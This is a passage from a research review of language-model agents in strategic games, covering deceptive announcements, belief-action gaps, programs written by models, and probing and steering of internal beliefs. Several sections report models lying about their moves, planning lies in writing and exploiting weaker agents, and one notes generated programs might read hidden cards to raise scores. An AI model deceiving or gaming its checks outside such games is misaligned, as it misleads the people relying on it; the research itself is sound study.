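| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Public Goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
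| Llama 4 Maverick, Public Goods | 89% | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

More honest announcements did not always bring more cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill. The expensive dish is worth $10 and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if all five order the cheap dish, but only $2 if all five order the expensive one. A diner still always gains by switching to the expensive dish, because it adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to their share of the bill. Claude's agents earned almost exactly $2 in every round, which indicates that they kept ordering the expensive dish even as they became more honest about it.

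In Public Goods, Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 as its announcements became honest. The higher payoff suggests that players cooperated more. GPT-5.2's announcements became just as honest, but its payoff ended near 5.00, the amount players earn if nobody contributes.

### Who loses when models are mixed

Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed different models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged $0.82 per round, while the others averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02, while the others averaged $2.62. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 showed no such gap. Both models ordered the expensive dish every time, lied about it at first, and had stopped lying by the fourth round.

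The paper's explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, that Llama may just have a habit of ordering the cheap dish, which other players can exploit with or without lies. The payoffs are what we would expect if the others always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time among Claude agents and a third of the time among GPT-5.2 agents. Llama lost most to the Claude agents, who deceived only 14% of the time, compared with 79% for the GPT-5.2 agents. In all-Llama groups, Llama agents ordered the cheap dish almost every time even though the others announced the expensive one.

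An agent can also earn more than the others without exploiting them. In the El Farol Bar game, one Claude agent averaged $7.40, while the four Llama agents playing with it averaged $0.04. The Llama agents nearly always stayed home, which earns nothing, so Claude had the bar to itself.

### Predicting a partner without adapting

Repeated games also show whether a model uses what it learns about others. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In a common version, a player earns 10 points if both choose its favorite, 7 if both choose the other's favorite, and nothing if they differ. If the partner alternates between the two options, a player who always chooses its favorite averages 5 points per round, while one who matches the partner's choice each round averages 8.5.

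Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but coordinated badly in the Battle of the Sexes. To find out why, they asked it to predict the moves of a partner that alternated between the two options. In the original 2023 version of the study, GPT-4 predicted them correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third when it watched a recorded game. It still did not adjust its own play, which is a clear example of a belief–action gap. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests of social reasoning, therefore scores predicting a partner separately from adapting to one.

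*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still coordinated erratically in ten-round games against several partners, including one who alternated. It did better with added software that tracked the partner's strategy and revised the model's, though each result averages only five games. Letting the players talk does not reliably help either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that in English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better in this game without messages.

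Newer models that reason before answering are better at finding a move that is best whatever the partner does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a game in which one option earned 8 or 7 points, depending on the partner, and the other earned 7 or 3. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, chose the better option in every round. Models without reasoning often did not, and seemed to copy their partner instead.

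Coordination is harder because the best move depends on the partner. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), which tested Qwen 3.5-27B, suggests that predicting the partner's move before choosing may be enough for play to settle into an equilibrium, and taking turns is one of the equilibria. But in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning made coordination worse. Pairs of agents mostly coordinated cleanly when they answered directly, but with reasoning, the second player began to insist on its own preferred option.

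None of these studies tests a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra against an alternating partner. Shadarevian and colleagues' card games suggest that such a model would adapt to one. In those games, GPT-5.4 responded almost perfectly to opponents whose full policies it could read, and an alternating partner's policy is simple enough to work out in a few rounds.

### From a broken announcement to intent

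A model whose move contradicts its message may have planned to mislead. It may also have misread the payoffs, changed its choice after sending the message, or chosen the message and the move independently, as if by two coin flips. Two such flips disagree half the time, which is close to the highest rate Taylor and Bergen saw. An ideal player would also lie half the time against an equally clever opponent, so the rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

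| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about the rules | Mismatches even where they hurt the speaker | Quiz the model on the payoffs, and include games in which lying costs points |
| Inconsistent sampling | Mismatches in both directions, whatever the payoffs | Repeat the same prompt, set all payoffs to zero, and compare the directions |
| Change of mind | The announcement fits the plan, but the move does not | Record a plan before the announcement |
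| Strategic lying | Fewer mismatches when the message cannot help | Have the listener choose first, or tell the model that the listener will ignore it |

Taylor and Bergen's controls make chance an unlikely explanation for why the 11 models misled less when the payoffs were zero. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reduces sampling noise by asking for each decision five times and using the most common answer, which shows what a model usually does but doesn't explain why.

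A written plan to lie is good evidence that the agent didn't just change its mind, but the method of *When Agents Lie* probably makes planned lies more common. In the first prompt, the agent answers separate questions about what it will do and what it will say, which hints that the two can differ. Later prompts include the agent's plan, so an agent that wrote "announce cheap, order expensive" may simply be following it. Running the same games without the planning step would show how much that step affects lying.

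Even a planned lie can be pointless. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, and had usually written down this plan beforehand. No diner gains by making others expect an expensive order. In the El Farol Bar game, they said they would go, then stayed home and earned nothing. By the paper's definition, these are among the most premeditated lies in the study, but they look more like a confused habit than an attempt to profit.

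The best evidence for strategic deception would combine a plan to mislead with a sharp drop in lying when the model can no longer influence the listener. *When Agents Lie* records such plans but never removes the incentive to lie within a game, while Taylor and Bergen remove it without recording a separate plan. Taylor and Bergen make no claim about intent and compare their models to birds that feign injury to lure predators away, which biologists call deceptive without assuming that the birds mean to deceive. Written plans also may not reflect the process that produced the move, so other researchers try to read a model's beliefs directly from its activations.

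## Strategies that models write out as text or code

Some researchers have a model write its whole strategy before play, as text or as a program. They can then run the strategy against any opponent as often as they like, and ask a model to write another one that beats it. Several of the studies below repeat this search for a winning counter-strategy many times, so that each new strategy exposes the weaknesses of earlier ones.

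### Fictitious play in words

In Kuhn poker, players who always respond to the opponent's latest strategy cycle between bluffing with every jack and never bluffing. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player instead responds to the average of all the opponent's past strategies.

Suppose the first player always checks at the start. The second player bluffs with the jack whenever the first player has so far called with less than a third of their queens. The first player calls with the queen whenever the second player has so far bluffed with more than a third of their jacks. Both players keep switching between always and never, but their average bluffing and calling rates settle at one third, the equilibrium. Averages formed this way always approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

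In June 2026, Shen and colleagues adapted this method to strategies written in words. A language model carries out every step:

1. It writes a first strategy for each seat, using only the rules.
2. For each seat, it merges all the strategies written so far into one text that stands for their average.
3. For each seat, it writes a new strategy meant to beat the opponent's merged text.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then merges each seat's strategies one last time. The result is the strategy that goes into play.

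Averaging texts is harder than averaging numbers. If one strategy bluffs with every jack and the next with none, the average strategy bluffs with a jack half the time. The model is prompted for both a uniform mixture of the strategies and the principles they share, but these two share no principle about bluffing with jacks. A merged text could easily lose the mixing that fictitious play is meant to produce.

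The benchmark has 13 games and negotiations, scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. All methods in the table use the same mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B, to write the strategies and to follow them. The robustness columns give a strategy's lowest score over ten rounds in which another model tries to exploit it.

| How the model writes the strategy | Tournament score | Robustness, all games | Robustness, Liar's Dice | Robustness, Kuhn poker |
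|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.277 |
| Criticizing its own strategy | 0.477 | 0.348 | 0.484 | 0.273 |
| Debate between two copies | 0.496 | 0.363 | 0.516 | 0.266 |
| Reasoning level by level about the opponent | 0.527 | 0.369 | 0.516 | 0.328 |
| Responding to the latest strategy only | 0.491 | 0.374 | 0.477 | 0.305 |
| Fictitious play | 0.533 | 0.421 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

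Fictitious play clearly improved robustness, but its lead in the tournament over level-by-level reasoning was within the margin of error. Extra rounds of writing did not help on their own. Self-criticism and debate, which do not ask the model to consider the opponent's strategy, did about as well as a single attempt.

Averaging over past strategies can also lower scores. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, responding only to the latest strategy scored 0.899 in the tournament, while fictitious play scored 0.500. Responding only to the latest strategy quickly led to always defecting, which is hard to beat when only the winner matters. The merged text in fictitious play still contained traces of earlier, more cooperative strategies.

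The Kuhn poker scores are poor evidence about bluffing, because the benchmark records only who won. If a match is a single hand, as the paper's description suggests, losing two chips is no worse than losing one. A player who faces a bet should then always call, since folding guarantees a loss, so no bluff would succeed. This would remove the balance between bluffing and calling that makes Kuhn poker a useful test. Liar's Dice scores are easier to interpret because the game normally ends in just a win or a loss. Fictitious play was the most robust of these methods in that game.

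The attacking model usually did the most damage in its second to fourth rounds. It often did worse in later rounds, which a solver would not do, and Shen and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting.

### Revising a strategy between hands

In *PolicyEvol-Agent* (Yu and Feng, 2025), a model rewrites its strategy during a match of Leduc poker. The strategy describes how often to take each action with each type of card. After a hand, when the opponent's card is face up, the model compares its written strategy with the record of play to find decisions that won or lost chips. It updates its description of the opponent, then adjusts its own strategy in response. In the next hand, it uses both to estimate the opponent's card and the chance of winning with each legal move.

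Qwen-Max finished ahead of all five opponents after 100 hands. It won 123 chips from a neural network trained by self-play, 21 and 12 from two other learning programs, 35 from a CFR program, and 41 from Suspicion-Agent, an earlier language model agent that also used Qwen-Max. Without the step that revises the strategy, it won only 6 chips from the CFR program and lost 28 to Suspicion-Agent.

These matches are too short to establish much. Players win or lose between 1 and 14 chips per hand. Even if a typical swing were only three chips, luck alone could move a 100-hand total by about 60 chips in either direction. By that estimate, only the 123-chip win is clearly more than luck. In the match against CFR, either the model was lucky or the CFR program was far from equilibrium, because a program at equilibrium could not lose on average when players share the seats equally.

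The agent often raises from the small blind, where it acts first. Yu and Feng interpret this as a bluffing strategy, but it is evidence of bluffing only if the agent makes many of these raises with weak cards.

### Programs that respond to other programs

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, have Gemini 2.5 Pro write strategies as Python programs. Their method builds on an older one, policy-space response oracles, which trains a neural network to beat a mixture of earlier networks. Here the language model replaces the training:

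1. The pool starts with one program.
2. The software plays every program in the pool against every other and records the payoffs.
3. It solves this table of payoffs for an equilibrium, which gives each program a probability.
4. The model receives the rules and either the code or a description of the opposing programs, and writes a program to beat the mixture.
5. The new program joins the pool, and the software solves the larger table. The cycle runs 20 times.

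In single-round rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with "always rock" would gain "always paper" and then "always scissors". The equilibrium mixture would then give each strategy a probability of one third, and no new program could beat it on average. Fictitious play weights all past strategies equally, whereas this method drops any strategy that isn't part of the equilibrium.

The model can write each response in one attempt, or revise a losing program up to ten times. A third option is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to repeatedly edit a population of programs and favors those that score well.

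Hennes and colleagues first tested the final mixtures in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. Random play is an equilibrium, but it earns nothing from predictable opponents. The opponents were 43 programs from past competitions, ranging from one that always plays rock to the competition winners.

| Player | Average points per match | Points lost to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs revised up to ten times | 159.8 | 37.7 |
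| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Programs written in one attempt, with opponents described | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Programs written in one attempt, with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting each move | 193.2 | 67.2 |

Information about the other programs barely changed the model's average result but greatly improved its worst one. Without that information, the model wrote programs that beat simple opponents but lost more than 600 points to an opponent that could read them. This is good evidence that the model used what it learned about its opponents.

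The last row shows a language model in direct play. Gemma 3 predicted the opponent's next move from the record, and software played the move that beats it. This method earned more on average than the programs, but it requires a call to the model in every round, which a finished program does not. The neural networks are a weak comparison, since a player who chose at random would have done much better than they did.

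### Leduc poker: exploiting opponents and being exploited

Hennes and colleagues also used matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, in which a program can learn from earlier hands. They used only three test opponents: a CFR+ equilibrium policy, a player that always calls, and one that folds whenever possible.

| Player | Against equilibrium | Against always calling | Against always folding |
|---|---|---|---|
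| Programs from AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| Programs revised up to ten times | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
| Programs written in one attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 |
| Neural networks | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| CFR+ equilibrium | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

The AlphaEvolve programs won far more from the player who always calls than the equilibrium policy did, and lost only slightly to that policy. Much of that success came from search, since the same model's first attempts lost more than four times as much to the equilibrium policy as the programs that AlphaEvolve had tested and edited did.

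The paper uses the worst result against the three opponents to approximate exploitability, and its shorter conference version concludes that the AlphaEvolve programs effectively match CFR+. The test cannot support that conclusion, because the equilibrium opponent does not win more when a program bluffs at the wrong rate, and the other two opponents ignore their cards and never adapt.

A clever opponent can also manipulate what a program learns. The opponent could fold often at first, teaching the program that bluffs succeed, and then start calling. Ahmadi and colleagues study this kind of deception, but none of the three test opponents attempts it.

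### What a reader can find in the code

The paper prints the Leduc program with the highest average winnings, and its code shows how it decides to bluff. It counts how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in each betting situation, and estimates its own chance of winning if both players show their cards. It then compares the value of each legal move. For a raise, the calculation is roughly

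value of raising = P(fold) × pot + P(call) × average result if called.

Suppose the pot holds four chips, and raising with a weak hand loses three on average if the opponent calls. The raise then earns 4p − 3(1 − p) chips on average, where p is the probability that the opponent folds, so it is profitable when p exceeds 3/7. The program learns to raise with any card against the player who always folds, and only with strong hands against the one who always calls.

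This program bluffs without estimating what the opponent believes, using only a record of how often the opponent folds. Its choices are deterministic because it always picks the move with the highest estimated value, but its play varies as its records change from hand to hand. An opponent who had read the code and tracked the same records could work out exactly which cards it would raise with.

The code also contains the program's beliefs, which makes them easier to check than a language model's. Suppose the program holds a queen. Five cards remain, two jacks, one queen and two kings, so the opponent has a jack with probability 40%, a queen with 20% and a king with 40%. The program stores one weight per rank instead of one per card, and so it starts at a third for each. If the opponent raises before the shared card appears, the program multiplies the weights by 0.1 for the jack, 0.7 for the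 queen and 2 for the king:

| Opponent's card | Program's belief after the raise | Same multipliers with the correct starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 4% | 4% |
| Queen | 25% | 14% |
| King | 71% | 82% |

The total variation distance between the two beliefs is about 0.11. The multipliers are guesses, and they stay the same for every opponent, even one who raises with every card. This program still won the most, so a score against three simple opponents is weak evidence of how good a player's beliefs are.

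The comments in the code are a less reliable guide to how the program plays than the code itself. The opening comment describes a "bravery" setting that adapts to the opponent, but the program's setup creates no such setting. According to its comment, one function adapts this setting, but it only records which seat the program occupies.

The rock-paper-scissors program with the highest average winnings also estimates which move its opponent predicts it will play. It runs 32 predictors at once and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another has 32 times the influence. One of them finds the method that currently predicts the opponent best, assumes that the opponent uses the same method, and applies it to the program's own past moves. If the result suggests that the opponent predicts rock, this predictor forecasts that the opponent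 will play paper and votes for scissors.

This is a working second-order belief written in code, but Gemini may not have invented it. The winning programs in the old competitions also kept large sets of predictors and switched to whichever worked best, and people have written about those programs for decades. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the training data probably included such strategies, but argue that the model still had to fit its response to a new mixture of opponents each time. The poor worst-case result without opponent information supports their argument.

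### When players can read each other's programs

In Code-Space Response Oracles, the model reads its opponents' code, but the finished programs do not read each other. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program. This removes one kind of hidden information, the opponent's plan, and makes new strategies possible. For example, in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

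Deception in such a game has to work through the code. A player might put a comment promising cooperation above a line that defects, or hide the condition for defecting in a long function. Running the program on test cases gets around a misleading comment but may not trigger a rare condition. Anticipating an opponent's moves therefore depends partly on reading its code correctly.

The rock-paper-scissors results suggest that reading code was not easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it had one attempt and saw all the opposing programs, its combined score (average winnings minus the worst loss) was 63.5 with descriptions in words and −54.3 with source code. The source-code scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. A model that can test and revise its program can correct a misreading of the opponent's code. With revision and only the five most important opponents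 in the prompt, the score was 122.1 with source code and −44.3 with descriptions.

### Poker bots and coding agents

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues ask models to build complete poker programs and revise them over five stages. The programs then compete in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, came first. The best models' programs generally played a balanced or aggressive style, while those near the bottom were more defensive.

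The ranking depends on both poker judgment and programming skill. A model with good poker judgment may write a slow or faulty program, and a model that programs well may implement standard advice about starting hands without analyzing the game. The ranking also depends on which other programs took part.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code write policies, run them, and use the results to decide what to change. One of the games is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players must infer what their partners know and mean, but have no reason to deceive them.

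Other studies of policy code leave out hidden information. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has a model write and revise Python policies for social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict. The policies can read the state of the game and always make the same move in the same state. All the agents run the same program, so the model designs the group's behavior and doesn't have to anticipate a rival's strategy.

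### Evolving programs that search

A model can also write a general method for computing moves. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 3.5 Flash to write C++ programs that plan by simulation. In a card game, such a program deals the opponent a possible hand that fits the information available so far, simulates play from there, and repeats this up to 1,000 times before choosing a move.

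The system evolved two kinds of code. One is a search method that works in any game and decides which moves to explore. The other encodes knowledge about a particular game: which moves look promising, how good a position is, and a belief about which hidden cards the opponent probably holds.

Li and colleagues selected the programs without using exploitability, then measured it in three small games. The table gives the averages over the two seats, in each game's own units, with 1,000 simulations per decision.

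| Program | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.4583 | 2.3736 | 0.7807 |
| Standard search | 0.1698 | 1.5171 | 0.5700 |
| Evolved search only | 0.1237 | 0.9521 | 0.5659 |
| Evolved search, move preferences and position values | 0.1508 | 0.9074 | 0.4748 |
| All of these plus evolved beliefs | 0.1294 | 1.2074 | 0.5703 |
| CFR after 100 passes | 0.0082 | 0.0957 | 0.0224 |

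The evolved search method produced the most reliable improvement. In Leduc poker, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than the standard method was with 1,000.

Adding evolved beliefs made the best Leduc program worse, raising its exploitability from 0.9074 to 1.2074. In Liar's Dice, exploitability rose from 0.4748 to 0.5703. Li and colleagues explain that the belief code infers hidden cards from the opponent's moves, based on how the opponents used during evolution played. A perfect opponent plays differently and can exploit the false inference.

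The explanation is sound, but the two large increases overstate the harm. The standard errors with evolved beliefs were 0.17 in Leduc and 0.09 in Liar's Dice, so either increase could be due to chance. Averaged over all the combinations and numbers of simulations, the evolved beliefs raised exploitability by only 0.059 in Leduc and 0.021 in Liar's Dice, and slightly reduced it in Kuhn poker. It is safer to conclude that the evolved beliefs did not help against a perfect opponent.

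Even the best of these programs is easy to exploit. In Kuhn poker, the lowest exploitability any of them reached is more than twice the 1/18 (0.056) that results from never bluffing in the second seat. With more simulations, this kind of search tends to settle on a single move, but bluffing at the right rate requires mixing two moves.

The simulator stores the opponent's real card, and a generated program might read it by mistake or because doing so raises its score. The program would then appear to infer the opponent's hand when it had only looked it up. Li and colleagues therefore checked that each program's imagined hands matched only what the player had seen, and penalized any that failed. They also inspected the code for direct access to hidden cards.

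### Writing the algorithm that computes the policy

After only 100 passes, ordinary CFR produced a strategy for Leduc that was about a tenth as exploitable as the best evolved program. A model with coding tools could therefore do very well in a small game by writing a solver instead of a strategy. Since CFR is published, the model might even write the solver from memory.

In a February 2026 study, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve multi-agent learning algorithms. The AlphaEvolve system started from the solver CFR+ and let the model edit three functions, which control how regrets add up, how they determine the current policy, and how the policies contribute to the final average. Each edited solver ran for 1,000 iterations on four training games, and the system favored those with the lowest exploitability. The researchers then tested the best solver on 14 other games.

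Removing one part of the winning solver at a time showed that three changes mattered most:

- It leaves the first 500 policies out of the average. Without this delay, exploitability in a typical test game was about 100 times higher.
- It forgets bad results quickly. On each pass, it keeps only a third to a half of an action's accumulated negative regret. CFR+ resets such totals to zero.
- It adds the latest regret a second time, as a forecast of the next one.

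The delay suits the test well because it discards exactly the first half of a 1,000-pass run. The researchers did not establish whether the same delay would work in much longer or shorter runs.

The model had also added complicated parts that helped mainly in the training games. When the researchers kept only the three main changes, exploitability rose about sixfold in a typical training game but fell by roughly a quarter in a typical test game. People decided which parts to keep, so the best solver came from both the model's proposals and human judgment.

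The February study applied the same approach to the method behind Code-Space Response Oracles, but reversed the tasks. Hennes and colleagues had the model write the responses while a fixed solver computed the mixture. In the February study, the model wrote the code that computes the mixture, and an exact calculation supplied the best responses. Both experiments produce policies for games such as Leduc, but they test different abilities. The model has to find a weakness in particular opponents to write a response, whereas improving a solver requires ideas about regret and averaging and no decisions about play, such as whether to bluff with a jack.

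## Probes and steering inside the model

Any belief a language model holds about the opponent's cards exists only as a pattern in thousands of unlabeled numbers, whereas a Python program keeps its estimate in a named variable that anyone can read. Researchers use *probes* to read information from the model's numbers, and *steering* to change them and see whether the model plays differently. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses open-weight models.

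### How probes and steering work

A language model processes its prompt in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations at the last token of the prompt matter most here because the model calculates the start of its reply from them.

A *linear probe* is a formula that estimates something from the activations, such as the probability that the opponent will play A. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, without changing the model. Researchers choose the weights using activations recorded from many games in which they know the right answer, then test the probe on new games.

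Suppose a model had only two activations, with values 2 and 1, and the probe had weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.4. The total would be 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.4, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts into a probability of 60%.

Steering often uses the same weights as the probe. Adding twice the weights to the activations changes them to 3 and −1, which raises the total to 2.9 and the probe's estimate to 95%. The estimate has to rise because the researcher has shifted the activations in the direction the probe measures, so the test is whether the model's move changes too.

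A probe can be accurate even if the model hasn't computed what the probe predicts. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi et al., 2025) trained a small model on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a more complex probe about 98%. With the other players' cards hidden, the complex probe's estimates of the chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with simulated chances. But the probes worked best in the earliest layers, before the model had done much processing, so the complex probe may itself have computed the hand type from the cards. The study also did not test whether the model used this information.

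### Decoded beliefs and stated beliefs

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, combined probes, steering and game theory to find out where poor play comes from. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, in three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time. The prompt shows the payoffs and all earlier moves. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to infer.
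- A larger version of Kuhn poker has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- The Chameleon has four players.

The researchers prompted the models only for a move. They compared beliefs decoded by linear probes with the answers the models gave when asked directly. The five things to infer were the matrix-game opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a matrix game before any moves, an opponent's card in poker, the secret word in The Chameleon, and the chameleon's identity.

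Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for all of these except the secret word. For that word, they used a cruder method than a trained probe, measuring how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. The results changed little when the researchers renamed the moves or presented the matrix games as business decisions, although the smaller models inferred the opponent's strategy less well in the business version.

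The comparison gives the probes an advantage, however, because they are trained on hundreds or thousands of games with the answers supplied, while the model gets only a question. Some of the difference may come from this training rather than from knowledge the model had but didn't state. The probes did beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the training data, so they learned more than how often each answer occurs.

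In round 15 of the matrix games, a probe needed little training to decode the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations, but much more to decode the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by making a good first impression and cheating in the middle rounds. They did not test that strategy, and a move that is hard to decode may still affect what the model does.

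### Adding steps of inference

In another set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers varied how much work it took to tell the types apart.

| Steps | How the two types differ | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One | Each plays A with a different stated probability | Compare the opponent's moves with both probabilities |
| Two | Each has one stated probability for blue rounds and another for red rounds | Separate the rounds by color, then compare |
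| Three | Each has a different table of payoffs | Work out both equilibria, then compare |

With one step, probes on the two larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it stayed there or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate. A more complex probe showed the same decline, so the information had not simply moved into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

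The models' moves did not follow this pattern. In a version where the prompt always included the payoffs, the share of moves that were best responses was lower with two steps than with one, then rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen with three. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without identifying the opponent's type.

Ties could also explain part of the rise. In the paper's example of a three-step game, the second type plays A 70% of the time in equilibrium. Against that mix, A earns 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 8.8 = 6.14 points on average, and B earns 0.7 × 8.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 6.14. Neither move is a mistake, so the score depends on how the researchers counted ties.

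### Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule

A player should also change its beliefs by the right amount after each move. Suppose the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63, and both types are equally likely at the start. If the opponent plays A, the odds in favor of the second type become 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 to one, a probability of 69%. If the opponent then plays B, we multiply the odds by 0.37/0.72, which lowers them to about 1.16 to one, or 54%.

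The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* compares such updates with the ones a model makes. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced it. For each new piece of evidence, it uses two numbers:

expected update = log(probability of the evidence under type 2 / probability under type 1)

observed update = log(new odds) − log(old odds)

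After the first A, the expected update is log 2.25 = 0.81. If the model's belief in the second type rises only from 50% to 60%, its odds go from 1 to 1.5. The observed update is then log 1.5 = 0.41, which is in the right direction but half the expected size.

The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many cases. A model that always updated half as much as it should would still get a perfect score of 1. Researchers therefore also report the slope of the line through the points, which would be 0.5 for this model and 1 for an ideal one. Imran and colleagues tested models of up to about 15 billion parameters on ordinary text, such as a speaker's remarks about literature and their favorite author. Larger models had higher coefficients, up to 0.74, but every model updated too little. The slopes they list, for ten of the models, were between 0.30 and 0.48.

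Sobotka and colleagues applied the coefficient to decoded and stated beliefs in games. Decoded beliefs initially followed Bayes' rule more closely than stated ones, but their coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix games began near 1 and then dropped, which means it increasingly underreacted to new moves.

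This may be because the activations record the share of A moves so far rather than a running total of the evidence. The tenth move can change that share by at most a tenth, whereas Bayes' rule gives the tenth move as much weight as the first. The result is clearest in the matrix games, where the prompt gives each type's probabilities. In the other two games, the researchers had to estimate how likely each move was from the language models' probabilities, so the coefficient there measures consistency with the models' own predictions.

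### From belief to action

Kingston and colleagues measured the belief–action gap from models' stated beliefs and moves, while Sobotka and colleagues measured it from activations, using 1,000 matrix games with random payoffs between 0 and 10. For each game, they decoded the model's belief about its opponent and calculated the best response to that belief. They then compared the average payoff of these best responses with the average payoff of the model's own play.

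The best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the rest. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

The 95% figure overstates the gap because it compares a single best move with the model's full set of move probabilities. A model that chose the best move 99% of the time would still count as having room to improve. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison using each model's most likely move, but the 34.4% figure better indicates the size of the problem.

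Ignoring beliefs does not explain all of the shortfall, either. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With payoffs drawn at random, half of all two-by-two games have a move like this. A model that misses such a move has failed to compare the payoffs, and a more accurate belief about the opponent would not help.

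Some of Llama's bad moves come from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to Llama's decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was the best response, the probability Llama gave it was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers switched the labels so that B came first in the prompt. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* instead preferred whichever move came first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced Llama's bias.

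Putting the belief in the prompt changed the models' move probabilities considerably in all three games, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. The models didn't consistently find the best response to the written belief.

### Steering beliefs and behavior

To test whether the decoded beliefs affect moves, Sobotka and colleagues steered the activations toward a particular belief, for example that a poker opponent holds a high card. They then compared the model's move probabilities with those in a matching game where the opponent really held one and played accordingly. They counted steering as successful if it brought the model's probabilities closer to those in the matching game, which a random change would do about half the time.

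In the matrix games, steering succeeded in around 70% of trials. In poker, it succeeded about 50% of the time with gpt-oss, which is no better than chance. Steering toward a secret word in The Chameleon also did no better than chance, but that test used the cruder word-matching method. The decoded beliefs therefore have some influence on moves in the matrix games, but the success rate doesn't show how much, because any shift in the right direction counts as a success, however small.

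Other studies have steered traits instead of beliefs. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering toward altruism made a model give more to the other player when it divided sums of up to $100. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects, and strong steering could make the model's choice contradict its stated reasoning. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) found that steering changed how often negotiating models apologized or expressed thanks, but did not significantly change prices or how often they reached a deal.

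### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use in its decision. It may also capture only part of a richer belief, in which case a weak steering effect would show that the researchers had steered along the wrong direction.

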